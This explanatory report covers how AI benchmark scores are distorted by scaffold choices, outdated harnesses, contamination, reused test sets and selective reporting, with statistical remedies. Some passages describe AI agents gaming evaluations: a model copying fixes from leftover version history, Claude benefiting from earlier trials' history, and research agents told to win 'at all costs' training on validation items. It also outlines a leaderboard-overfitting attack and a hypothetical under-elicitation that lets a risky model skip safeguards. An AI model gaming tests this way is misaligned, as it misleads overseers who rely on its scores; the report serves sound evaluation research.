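# How repeated test conditions, outdated test harnesses and selective testing distort AI evaluation results

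## What an AI test score measures and how it can be too high

An AI evaluation is a test of what an artificial intelligence system can do. Most are benchmarks, which are sets of items (single questions or tasks) with a rule for scoring the answers. The result is usually one number, the share of items the system got right. Developers publish this score when they launch a model, and companies use it to choose coding tools, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, describes how the company relies on such scores for decisions about safety and release. The European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for classifying a model as a systemic risk, as Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) note in *Measurement to Meaning*.

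Inflation is the amount by which a reported score exceeds the quantity people take it to measure. It can happen because evaluators keep reusing the same few items and conditions, because nobody updates the testing software, or because a developer chooses which tests to run and report. These faults enter at different points between the task and the reported score, so it helps to follow one task through the whole process.

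### From one bug report to a percentage

SWE-bench, a benchmark released in October 2023, contains 2,294 bug-fixing tasks from 12 popular Python projects. Each task comes from a real code change that fixed a reported problem and also changed the project's tests. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, with three engineers per task, and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. So people had chosen the projects, the language and what counts as a clear task before any model ran.

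One of the 500 items concerns pylint, a program that checks Python code. A user complained that its diagram-drawing component ignored type hints, which are programmers' notes on what kind of value a variable holds. The task file contains the complaint, a pointer to the code from before the fix, and two lists of tests. Tests on the first list fail on the broken code and should pass after a correct fix, while those on the second already pass and must keep passing. The model receives the complaint and the code, but not the tests.

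A language model on its own takes in text and puts out text. To let it work on a project, evaluators wrap it in a scaffold of prompts, tools, memory and retry rules. *MedicalHarness* (2026) reduces the scaffold to three procedures. One builds the text the model receives at each step, one carries out the action in the model's output and returns the result, and one determines when to stop. For the pylint bug, the model might output a command to open a file, receive the file's contents, output an edit, run some tests of its own and try again.

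Somebody chose every part of that loop, including the wording of the instructions, the list of tools, how much of its earlier work the model can still see, what happens after a malformed reply, whether the model can reach the internet, and the limits on steps and time. For example, ProgramBench, a Meta benchmark in which an agent must rebuild a program that it can run but not read, allows a thousand steps and six hours, according to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*.

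The scaffold can greatly affect a score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified, the model Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standardised scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, the coding product of its developer, Anthropic. The research group Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold moved SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for one model and 15 for another.

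Evaluators also choose the sampling temperature (how randomly the model picks each next word), how much reasoning the model may do, and which company's servers run it. The choice of company can affect the score, because some providers that Epoch AI tried returned errors or cut-off answers, which counted as failures. The developer MiniMax reported that scores on tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark, differed by 23 points between its own interface for reaching the model and the common one.

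It can even be unclear which model a score describes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 runs behind safety filters. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's documentation, reports that 20.9% of the model's trials on a benchmark of command-line tasks hit a safety refusal, after which an older model took over. The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that a score without the filters describes a version the public cannot access.

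When the model stops, the scaffold sends the scorer a patch, a file that lists the lines to change. The scorer applies the patch and runs both lists of tests, either in a fresh copy of the project or in the workspace the agent has just used, which still contains whatever the agent left there. *AgentCompass* (2026) supports both options. The item counts as solved only if all the tests pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the pylint item's hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the complaint. A correct repair that uses another name therefore fails.

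A score also depends on how failed runs are counted. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* separately counts empty patches, runs that produced no result, and failures that appear to be caused by the test machine, but it keeps the machine's failures in the total. Other evaluators reduce the total instead. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 items for two of its models because of infrastructure problems. A model that solved 340 items would score 71% out of 477 but 68% out of 500.

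The number of attempts matters even more. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the arithmetic for an agent that succeeds on 75% of its tries. In three tries, it has about a 42% chance of succeeding every time and about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. An evaluator could truthfully report 42%, 75% or 98% for the same agent.

Last, someone puts the score in a table next to other scores. In a comparison that R&D World (2026) compiled in June, one Anthropic model scored 88.0 on a web-search benchmark as a single agent and 93.3 as a team of agents, while a rival's score on another test came with a note that it used the rival's own scaffold. According to Digital Applied, Anthropic averaged its coding scores over five trials at maximum effort and copied competitors' scores from their publications without rerunning the models. A reader who compares two columns of such a table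 is therefore comparing choices about how to test as well as the models themselves. This is why Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, treat a model and its scaffold together as the thing being tested for tasks of this kind.

A test condition is anything besides the item that can vary when a test runs, such as the prompt wording, random seed, starting state or environment layout. A protocol is a written statement, fixed before testing, of which tests the evaluators will run, how they will run them and what they will report. Without a protocol, an outsider cannot tell whether the evaluators made each of the choices above before or after getting the results.

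### Two uses of "harness"

The word "harness" has several meanings in this literature. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) traces it from horse tack to software testing, where it meant the scripts that run code under controlled conditions. Machine-learning researchers then borrowed it for the suite that runs a model through a benchmark, and agent builders later used it for the layer that turns a model into an agent. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) grew out of a conference where a contributor asked what the word meant and got conflicting answers.

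*Work Agents* (2026) distinguishes an agent harness, which manages context, tools and execution, from an evaluation harness, which sets up the task, records the run and checks the result. Below, "harness" means the evaluation harness in a broad sense, covering all the software between a model and its score, including the task loader, the environment, the agent harness (called the "scaffold" from here on), the budget limits and the scorer. This broad sense helps in tracing errors because a fault in the scorer can change a score as easily as a fault in the prompts. A harness is outdated when the models, the known faults or the correct answers have changed and nobody has revised it.

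### Which quantity the score estimates

Suppose the run was clean and the model solved 70% of the items. That figure could be taken as a measure of either of two quantities, which Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-3. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed items of the benchmark. Generalised accuracy is performance on all the potential items similar to them.

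Let *p* be the chance that the model solves a given item. Benchmark accuracy is the average of *p* over the 500 items in the file, while generalised accuracy is the average over the whole population of bugs from which those items could have come. The NIST definition covers only items, but the same reasoning applies to test conditions, so this report also averages generalised accuracy over the prompts, seeds and environments that the benchmark represents.

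The claim "model X can fix software bugs" depends on generalised accuracy, because people buy coding tools to fix new bugs, not the 500 in the benchmark, which maintainers repaired long ago. Generalised accuracy is harder to estimate because those 500 bugs are only a sample, and another sample would have given a different score. NIST's *New Report* shows that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy even when the difference in their generalised accuracy is not statistically significant. Keller and colleagues offer statistical models that reduce this uncertainty but require extra assumptions.

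Even a precise generalised accuracy applies only to its population of tasks, which for SWE-bench is something like "reported bugs in popular Python projects that came with tests". Broader claims depend on validity, the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation of a score. A result has internal validity if the factor credited with a difference in scores really caused it, external validity if the result carries over to other settings, and construct validity if the test measures the ability named in the claim.

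Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a harness defect that exaggerated a newer model's lead over an older one at database queries. The newer model tended to limit the number of rows a query returned, which happened to avoid the defect. When an Anthropic engineer fixed the defect, much of the lead disappeared.

SWE-CoWork, a benchmark from November 2026, puts agents in a simulated software company with colleagues and conflicting requirements. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the two leading models passed about 63% of the tests that check the code change itself, but fully completed fewer than 8% of their assignments. Some of that gap may arise because one failed test can make an assignment with many tests count as incomplete. Still, anyone who took 63% to mean that the models can do most of a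 programmer's job would be badly wrong.

### Random error and bias

Random error raises a score on one run and lowers it on the next. Epoch AI ran one model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, with several prompts and temperatures, and got averages from 74% to 80%. Repeated runs with the same settings varied about as much, so the settings may not explain the spread. With 198 questions and an accuracy near 77%, chance alone gives one run a standard error of up to three points. Doing four times as many runs halves the part of this error that comes from the model's inconsistency.

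Bias shifts a score in the same direction every time. If the pylint tests require a function name that no reader could infer, a thousand more runs will give a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Random error also becomes bias when someone chooses among noisy results. If an evaluator runs each test twice and always publishes the higher score, such as 62% rather than 58%, the published scores will be too high on average, even though the individual runs are not.

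### Three ways to get too high a score

Testing repeatedly on the same items under the same conditions can make a score too high. Suppose a team tests every new version of its coding agent on the same 100 bug reports, with the same prompt and starting files, and adjusts the agent after studying the failures from each run. After a dozen rounds, the agent fixes 80% of these bugs but only 66% of a large set of new bugs from the same projects. The 14-point gap is due to adaptive overfitting, which is the inflation that occurs when earlier scores on a test set guide later changes to a model.

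Repeated use of a test also gives its material time to leak. Contamination is the presence of test items, answers or close variants in a model's training data or in material it can access during the test. Scores on SWE-bench Verified suggest how much this could matter. OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 items, all ones that an earlier model had not solved consistently, and judged 59.4% of them, or 82 items, so flawed that they were extremely difficult or impossible to solve. In the June 2026 table from R&D World, Claude Fable 5 scores 95%, which means it failed only 25 items, so it must have passed at least 57 of the flawed ones. The score alone does not show how it passed them, and a strong model may sometimes guess what a hidden test requires. But OpenAI also found that every frontier model it probed could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks,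 which makes memorization an obvious possible explanation.

An outdated harness can make a score too high. For example, a harness built when models could do little more than edit files might leave the project's full version history on the test machine, including the later entry that contains the real fix. Early models never looked there, but a newer one could run a single command, copy the fix, and gain ten points without being any better at fixing bugs. Anthropic saw something similar in its own tests, where Claude gained an advantage on some tasks from the version history of previous trials. Deleting the history solves the problem, but new scores can then no longer be compared with earlier ones, so evaluators have to run the older models again on the revised harness, which is called re-baselining.

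Selective reporting means publishing some results and withholding others because of how they turned out. Suppose a developer runs its new model on eight coding benchmarks. The model beats its rival on three, ties on one and loses on four, but the developer includes only the three wins in its launch post. Every number in the post is accurate, yet the reader comes away with a false belief about which model is better. A developer can also select before testing, by not running the benchmarks on which it expects its model to lose.

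### When the score is too low

The same faults can also make a score too low. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers. An Anthropic researcher then found that the scorer rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved chance, so nobody could have reproduced them exactly. Anthropic reports that the score rose to 95% with the bugs fixed and a less restrictive scaffold. Faults in a single benchmark can raise some scores and lower others. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken, some because overly strict tests reject correct work and others because tests that check too little accept incomplete work.

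A developer loses some sales if its coding tool scores low, so it has good reason to find the cause. It has less incentive to look for faults when a low score works in its favor by supporting the claim that a model is not dangerous. Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards for any model that solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks. Its harness cuts off each attempt after 30 steps, a limit that suited older models. The new model would have scored 55% with 300 steps, but it scores 25% with 30, and the company releases it without the safeguards.

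The two claims also need different evidence. A few clean successes are strong evidence that a model can do something. To show that it can't, evaluators must give it a fair chance to succeed, with suitable tools, enough time and a scorer that recognises a right answer. Setting up a test so that a model performs as well as it can is called elicitation. A developer that ran no tests has done no elicitation, but it could still truthfully say "we found no evidence of dangerous capability".

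## Using the same test items again and again

Adaptive overfitting can build up even if nobody cheats or sees an answer, because part of any score is luck. With only 100 bug reports, as in the example above, luck typically shifts the score by about five points in either direction. The version that wins a round of testing is probably both a little better and a little luckier than its rivals. When the developer builds the next version on it, the real improvements carry over to new bugs, but the luck doesn't, because it was specific to those 100 reports.

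Picking the best of many results causes some of this distortion by itself. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) describes a cartoon in which scientists test one colour of jelly bean after another for a link with acne, until one passes the usual test of statistical significance. Statisticians have good corrections for that situation, because the list of colours did not depend on the results. The developer's case is harder, because every new version depends on the scores of the versions before it.

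### When scores guide the next attempt

Let *n* be the number of items and *k* the number of models tested on them. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) begins with the easy case, in which all *k* models exist before anyone sees a score. For one such model, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard limit on how far an average can stray from its expected value) limits the chance of an error larger than ε to 2·exp(−2ε²*n*). With *k* models, the chance that at least one score is that far off is at most *k* times as large. Solving for ε gives an error that grows as √(log *k* / *n*), which increases very slowly with *k*. With 10,000 items and 400 models, an evaluator can be 95% confident that every score is within 2.2 points of the truth. With 40,000 models, the margin is 2.7 points.

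This calculation assumes that the models do not depend on the test items. If a developer uses the first ten scores to design the eleventh model, that model depends on the items, and the inequality no longer applies to it. In the worst case, the error then grows as √(*k*/*n*), so an evaluator who simply publishes every score would need a hundred times as many items to keep the error the same for a hundred times as many models.

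Blum and Hardt devised an attack that reaches this worst case with no knowledge of the subject. Imagine a test of *n* yes/no questions whose answers are secret, where the only feedback is a score. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Fill in *k* answer sheets by tossing a coin, and submit them all.
2. Wherever a sheet scores below half, reverse all its answers, so that it would score above half.
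3. Build a final sheet by taking, for each question, the majority answer among the *k* sheets.

(Blum and Hardt throw the low-scoring sheets away, but reversing them makes use of the whole batch.)

With 10,000 questions and 400 sheets, coin-toss scores have a standard deviation of half a percentage point, so after the reversals the average sheet gets about 50.4% of the questions right. The sheets were filled in independently, so their small edges add up in a majority vote. On any one question, an average of 201.6 of the 400 votes are right, with a standard deviation of 10 votes. That average is 1.6 votes more than half, which makes the majority right about 56% of the time. For *k* sheets and *n* questions, the gain over 50% is roughly 0.32 × √(*k*/*n*) as long as *k* is well below *n*. Starting with 10,000 sheets instead of 400 would give about 79%. Throwing away the low sheets among the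 400, instead of reversing them, gives about 54.5%.

The attacker still knows nothing about the subject. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, only 4,000 of 12,000 questions counted towards the public score. The final answers were far better than chance on those 4,000 but no better than chance on the other 8,000.

The scores of the first 400 sheets are all accurate because the attacker filled them in before getting any feedback. Only the final sheet uses the feedback, so one adaptive step is enough for the attack to work. Keeping the answers secret doesn't prevent it. Rounding the scores doesn't help much either, unless the rounding is coarser than about 1/√*n* (one percentage point for 10,000 questions), because the attacker only needs to know which side of 50% each sheet fell on. Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, rounded scores to five decimal places at the time.

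### Two ways to ration the feedback

Two remedies from 2015 keep the same test items but limit what a developer can learn from them. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed a reusable holdout, which needs two samples from the same population. The analyst can use one sample, the training set, freely, but can access the other, the holdout set, only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each model the analyst wants to check, Thresholdout computes the accuracy on both sets. If the two figures are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. If they are far apart, the model has overfitted to the training set, and the analyst receives the holdout accuracy with calibrated random noise added.

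Most replies are therefore a single bit, and in the other replies the noise hides how much each holdout item contributed. Dwork and colleagues prove that the replies stay accurate no matter how the analyst chooses the models. The number of checks can be exponential in *n*, as long as the number that detect overfitting is at most quadratic in *n*.

The need for a matching training set is a restriction today because a language model's training data is nothing like a random sample of SWE-bench tasks. Comparing against accuracy on that data would be useless. An evaluator could publish half of a benchmark and use that half as the training set, but this would leave half as many holdout items.

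The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's own remedy, needs no training set. The organiser chooses a step size, say one point, and keeps a record of the best score so far. If a new submission beats the record by more than one point, the organiser publishes its score, rounded to the nearest point, as the new record. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old record, and the developer learns only that the submission was not a clear improvement. Suppose someone tries the coin-toss attack on 10,000 questions and the record starts at 50%. About one sheet in 44 will score above 51%, but once the first of these has raised the record, a later sheet must score above 52% to raise it again, and hardly any will. The attacker ends up with one or two useful sheets instead of 400.

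Blum and Hardt prove that the published record stays close to the true accuracy of the best model submitted so far, with an error of order (log *k* / *n*)^(1/3), whatever the developer does. The proof works by counting possible leaderboard histories. With one-point steps the record can rise only about 100 times, so a short list of which submissions raised it, and to what value, captures the whole history. The number of possible lists is limited, and each determines the developer's next model. All the models the developer could submit therefore belong to a limited set that does not depend on the test items, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error for all of them at once.

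One drawback of the Ladder is that a submission that fails to beat the record gets no score. Its error also shrinks more slowly, with the cube root of *n* rather than the square root as in the easy case, although Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, improved the error from 1/*n*^(1/3) to 1/*n*^0.4 by adding randomness. Entrants can also weaken the protection by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The Ladder seems to do little harm to honest entrants. When Blum and Hardt ran 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle photo contest through a version with an automatic step size, the top of the ranking changed by only a few swaps.

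### Fresh copies of old benchmarks

To find out how reusing a test had actually affected results, researchers built new test sets by repeating the original procedure and then ran old models on them.

Researchers had used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, to select image classifiers for years. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) collected new images that matched the originals as closely as they could, and found that accuracy fell by 4 to 10 points for a broad range of models. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, by the same group (2019), added ImageNet, a much larger benchmark with 1,000 classes, and reported drops of 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

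The pattern across models suggests that overfitting did not cause these large drops. If years of tuning had produced the high scores, the newest and highest-scoring models should have lost the most accuracy on the new images, because their developers had the most feedback to draw on. They lost the least. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images, and the models ranked in almost exactly the same order. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that the models handled the difference poorly.

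This largely rules out adaptive overfitting, but it doesn't make the scores reliable. Models' ImageNet accuracy fell by more than ten points on new photographs that a careful team had tried to match to the originals. The new images are only a sample too, and part of the drop may be because they are harder than typical ones. Either way, benchmark accuracy was a poor estimate of accuracy on that general kind of photograph, and the amount of reuse explains little of the error.

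Kaggle provides a cleaner test. It splits each competition's test set at random into a public part, whose scores entrants see during the competition, and a private part, whose scores stay hidden until the end. Because the split is random, harder items cannot explain a consistent gap between the two scores. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

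They looked most closely at the 34 competitions that used plain accuracy. In all but one, public and private scores agreed closely across the full set of submissions, and the organisers of the exception confirmed that its split was not properly random. Among the top 10% of submissions, where adaptive overfitting should be worst, two more competitions showed noticeable gaps. One had a public test set of only 90 items, and the other had about 4,000 items that came from just seven people's brain recordings. In the other competitions, the gaps were typically under one point. Statistical tests still found more small gaps than chance alone would produce, and more of them among the top submissions than among teams' first attempts.

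However, Kaggle limits how often a team can submit, so the study provides little evidence about developers who test in private as often as they like.

### Why the rankings mostly survived

One explanation is that everyone's score rises together. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured this in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They trained 36,000 models, covering eight model designs on each of five image and text benchmarks. For each design, they tried 30 random combinations of hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate). They then picked the best combination twice, once with a separate validation set, as textbooks require, and once with the test set itself.

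Tuning on the test set raised the average score of every design, by between 0.08 and 2.81 points. The gains were smallest on CIFAR-10 and largest on a small text benchmark. When all eight designs were tuned this way, the top design stayed the same on every benchmark, and only two pairs of designs with adjacent ranks swapped places. When only one design was tuned on the test set, it often overtook designs that would otherwise have ranked higher. This happened in 18 of the 40 combinations of design and benchmark.

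Tuning on the test set distorts scores much more than rankings when developers all do it. But random search is a mild form of reuse, as Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge, because each attempt ignores earlier results. A developer who reads the failures after every run learns far more from the test set.

Blum and Hardt had suggested another reason, that researchers may follow the Ladder without knowing it. Someone who checks only whether a new model beats the old one by a clear margin extracts very little information from the test set.

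Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested this idea with AI agents that do machine-learning research. Each agent repeatedly edited training code, trained a model and checked it against a validation set. Depending on the condition, the agent saw either the numerical score or a single bit indicating whether the new model had beaten the best so far. Across eight datasets, the agents that saw only the bit did as well as the others on held-out data, or slightly better. The exact scores apparently added nothing useful, which suggests that the improvements that mattered were large enough to detect without them.

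Bertran and colleagues also looked at how much information the winning strategies contained. They had one model summarise an agent's strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), then gave the summary to a fresh agent that had the training data but not the validation set. The fresh agent came within 5% of the original result, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. A summary that short cannot record the quirks of thousands of validation items. The Ladder rests on the same counting argument, but applies it to the information that goes into the search rather than the strategy that comes out.

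Bertran and colleagues got some of the agents to overfit by telling them to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs" and letting them see the validation items. Many began training on those items. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one. Fresh agents working from short summaries did not reproduce the advantage in any of the 38 cases, and they fell short at 6 of the other 64 checkpoints. An outsider could use the same method to check a suspiciously good result if the developer's strategy can be written down and rerun.

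These explanations apply to benchmarks with a single overall score. Many language-model benchmarks report a separate score for each of several tasks, and users weight the tasks differently, so there are many ways to be the best. Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that this can remove the Ladder's protection. For a fixed number of tasks, the number of test items needed grows as log *k*, where *k* is the number of submissions. Once the number of tasks reaches some multiple of log *k*, the number of items needed grows as √*k*, which is as bad as if the organiser had to give an accurate score for every submission. For a million submissions, log *k* is only about 14, so a fairly small number of tasks might be enough, but the theorem does not specify the multiple.

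They also tried a more realistic version of the coin-toss trick on stored results from four real benchmarks. They built thousands of "routers" from two language models with different weaknesses, each using a random rule to choose which model answered each question, and then combined the promising routers into a final one by majority vote. The final router did not deserve first place in any trial. Yet when the attacker saw overall scores only when they set a new record, it ranked first on the reused items but not on held-out items in 48.5% of trials, averaged over the benchmarks. This rose to 95.2% when the attacker also saw the task-by-task scores of every router that no earlier router had matched or beaten on every task.

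Requiring a minimum improvement before releasing anything reduced false winners much more with overall scores than with task-by-task scores. On HELM Capabilities, one of the four benchmarks, a margin of half a point cut false winners from 56% to 8.4% with overall scores, but only from 93.2% to 66.8% with task-by-task scores.

The attacks used 32,768 submissions on three of the benchmarks and 2,048 on the fourth. No human team submits that many times, and even Bertran's agents stopped after several hundred attempts. However, an automated search over prompts could plausibly make as many submissions as the attacks did. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development.

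### Models trained on the web

The image classifiers in the replication studies mostly learned from the same training images, which their developers had chosen and could inspect. A language model's training data comes from the web, which contains old benchmarks and discussions of their answers. Contamination can therefore inflate a model's score even on its first run of a benchmark. It also affects some models more than others, so the argument that rankings hold because all scores rise together no longer applies. Of the 40 designs, 18 gained places when they alone could tune on the test set, which gives some idea of how an uneven advantage can change a ranking.

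*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) tested language models on GSM1k, a new set of school maths problems that annotators wrote in the style of the public benchmark GSM8K and at a similar difficulty. Several families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time did about equally well on both sets. This uneven drop is closer to what contamination would produce than to the effect of harder problems, which should have lowered nearly every model's score, as the new ImageNet images did.

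OpenAI got more direct evidence of a leak by asking models for the test material in SWE-bench Verified. The models' answers show that the material had leaked, but not how many points the leak added to their scores, because a model may remember a fix that it could also have worked out.

Moritz Hardt, one of the Ladder's two inventors, discusses the wider problem in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He argues that benchmarks have always produced reliable rankings rather than reliable scores. When researchers built ImageNot, a dataset the same size as ImageNet but as different as possible in every other way, the main models of the ImageNet period still ranked in the same order. But web-scale training threatens the rankings too, because a weaker model may outrank a stronger one if it has had more practice at the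 kind of task in the test, even if no test items leaked.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, point out that language-model benchmarks often produce contradictory rankings, even when they are supposed to measure similar skills. They give every model the same extra training on the task before testing it, so that all of them are equally prepared, and this brings the rankings closer together. However, outsiders cannot retrain many of the leading commercial models, and a customer who will use a model as sold may care more about how it performs without the extra training.

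Hardt has since published a book on the subject. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he again calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". According to the article, he thinks they are fundamentally broken but fixable. That seems about right for reused test sets. The good record of ImageNet and Kaggle is solid evidence about models with known training data and a single score, but it is much less reassuring about a leaderboard that compares web-trained models across a dozen columns.

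### Secret, rotating and newly written items

Keeping test items private protects against contamination only until they leak, and testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding bad items, so they have to trust the benchmark's owner to check for them. OpenAI could discover that most of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it audited were seriously flawed because it had access to the tasks and their tests.

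Keeping test answers secret can also lead researchers to reuse a different dataset. The organisers of GLUE, a set of language tasks, withheld the test answers, so researchers reported results on the public development set instead. Fregonara and colleagues note that the developers of BERT and RoBERTa, two influential language models, tuned on that same set.

A secret test set is still open to adaptive overfitting if its owner publishes every score, as the coin-toss attack shows. Kaggle avoids this by hiding private scores from entrants until the competition ends. A set used this way is good for one round, because the published results will influence what developers build next. NIST's sealed tests, discussed below with other rules fixed in advance, are of the same kind.

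A cheaper option is to hold back part of an ordinary benchmark. For prompt tuning, *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends choosing the prompt on some of the items and scoring it on the rest. The score then shows what a given amount of tuning can be expected to achieve on new items, instead of how well the luckiest prompt did. However, the score is less precise because it is based on fewer items.

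Rotating benchmarks replace their items on a schedule. LiveBench, one of the four benchmarks that Allouah and Duchi attacked, regularly refreshes its questions to limit contamination. Rotation gives only limited protection against adaptive overfitting. If an organiser splits 10,000 items into ten batches of 1,000 and spreads 400 submissions evenly over them, each batch faces 40 submissions. The ratio *k*/*n* is then the same as for the full set, and so is the possible inflation within a batch. The benefit comes from testing the winner on the next batch, where the luck it accumulated on the previous one doesn't carry over.

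Scores on small batches are also noisy. If a model solves 70% of items, its score has a standard error of about 2 points on 500 items and 4.6 points on 100. New batches may also differ in difficulty, and the ImageNet copy shows that even a careful attempt to match the original can shift scores by more than ten points. Comparing this month's score with last year's therefore requires rerunning the old models on the new items, and some of those models will no longer be available.

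Writing new items from scratch gives the best protection for a while, but it takes the most labour. Roelofs and colleagues used Kaggle's records partly because assembling new test sets by hand was too laborious to repeat on a large scale. Items that require expert knowledge take even more work. OpenAI's screening of tasks for SWE-bench Verified took about 5,100 separate reviews by engineers, even though the tasks were based on existing bugs.

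Some researchers have tried to maintain a supply of new test items with dynamic benchmarks, in which people keep writing items that the latest models get wrong and developers then train on them. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the institute's researchers proved that progress under this scheme can stall after a few rounds. The scheme also needs people who can still write questions that the best models get wrong and check the answers, and Hardt's essay warns that evaluators are running out of ways to do that.

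## Too few prompts, settings and environments

A benchmark with plenty of fresh items can still give a wrong score if every item runs under the same prompt, settings and starting state. The prompt may happen to suit the model or confuse it. When an outside evaluator writes a single prompt without first trying it on the model, the score is about as likely to be too low as too high. The narrow conditions add random error, which the evaluator won't see because those conditions don't vary within the test.

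If a developer has trained or tuned a system under the same narrow conditions used in a test, the system does better in the test than elsewhere, and rerunning the test repeats the advantage. Whether the score is inflated depends on the claim it is used to support. If a company tunes a customer-service agent for one prompt and sells it with that prompt built in, a score with that prompt is a fair measure of the product. The same score would overestimate how well the underlying model does with prompts that other companies write.

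### How the errors add up

Suppose an evaluator runs *n* items under each of *c* conditions, *r* times each, and averages the results. If the items and conditions are random samples from the populations that the claim is about, the variance of the mean score is

*C*/*c* + *I*/*n* + *X*/(*nc*) + *R*/(*ncr*)

*C* is the variance between conditions, or how much the average over all items shifts from one prompt to another. *I* is the variance between items, some of which are harder than others. *X* is the interaction between conditions and items, which is large if particular prompts help with particular items. *R* is the variance between runs of the same item under the same condition. The square root of the total is the standard error of the score.

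The condition term does not depend on the number of items. If the standard deviation between prompts is 4 points, then *C* is 16, and a test with one prompt has a standard error of at least 4 points no matter how many items it has. With 16 prompts, that part of the error falls to 1 point.

To compare whole designs, let the other standard deviations be 30 points between items, 20 for the interaction and 28 between runs. (With these values, the four variances add up to 2,100, which is the variance of pass/fail results that average 70%.)

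| Design with 500 items | Total runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 1 run per item | 500 | 4.5 |
| 1 prompt, 16 runs per item | 8,000 | 4.3 |
| 16 prompts, each item run once under one of them | 500 | 2.3 |
| 16 prompts, each item run once under all of them | 8,000 | 1.7 |

Repeating the test 16 times with the same prompt takes 16 times as many runs and barely reduces the error. Dividing the original 500 runs among 16 prompts halves the error, and the only extra work is writing the prompts. An evaluator who can run each item only once should therefore usually vary the prompt from item to item.

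Comparisons between models are somewhat easier. If two models take the test with the same prompts, a prompt that makes every item harder lowers both scores, and its effect cancels out in the difference. The remaining error comes from prompts that favour one model over the other. Tasks can also favour one model, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends analysing variance components to check whether an apparent difference between agents is really an interaction between agents and tasks.

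### Items that come in groups

The formula also assumes that the items are independent. Many benchmarks contain groups of related items, such as several questions about one passage or several bugs from one project. A model that solves one item in a group is more likely to solve the others, so each extra item from the group adds less information than an unrelated item would.

When *n* items fall into groups of *m*, with a correlation of ρ between results in the same group, the effective number of items is *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ). For 500 items in 50 groups of 10, with a correlation of 0.3, the denominator is 3.7, so the 500 items are worth about 135 independent ones. An evaluator who ignores the grouping will report a standard error about half as large as the real one. Adding more items to the same 50 groups can never raise the effective number above 50/0.3, or about 167.

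Machine-generated variants are an extreme case. If a program turns 100 questions into 5,000 by changing names and numbers, and the correlation between scores on variants of the same question is again 0.3, the 5,000 provide about as much information as 318 independent questions.

### Robot arms that learned the layout

LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as picking up a bottle of salad dressing and putting it in a basket. Researchers mostly use it to test vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The usual test covers 40 tasks, with 50 attempts at each.

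*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) points out that the test tasks are the training tasks. The instruction, scene, objects and rule for success are the same, and only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to see. The 50 attempts are therefore close to 50 repeats of one condition that the model trained on.

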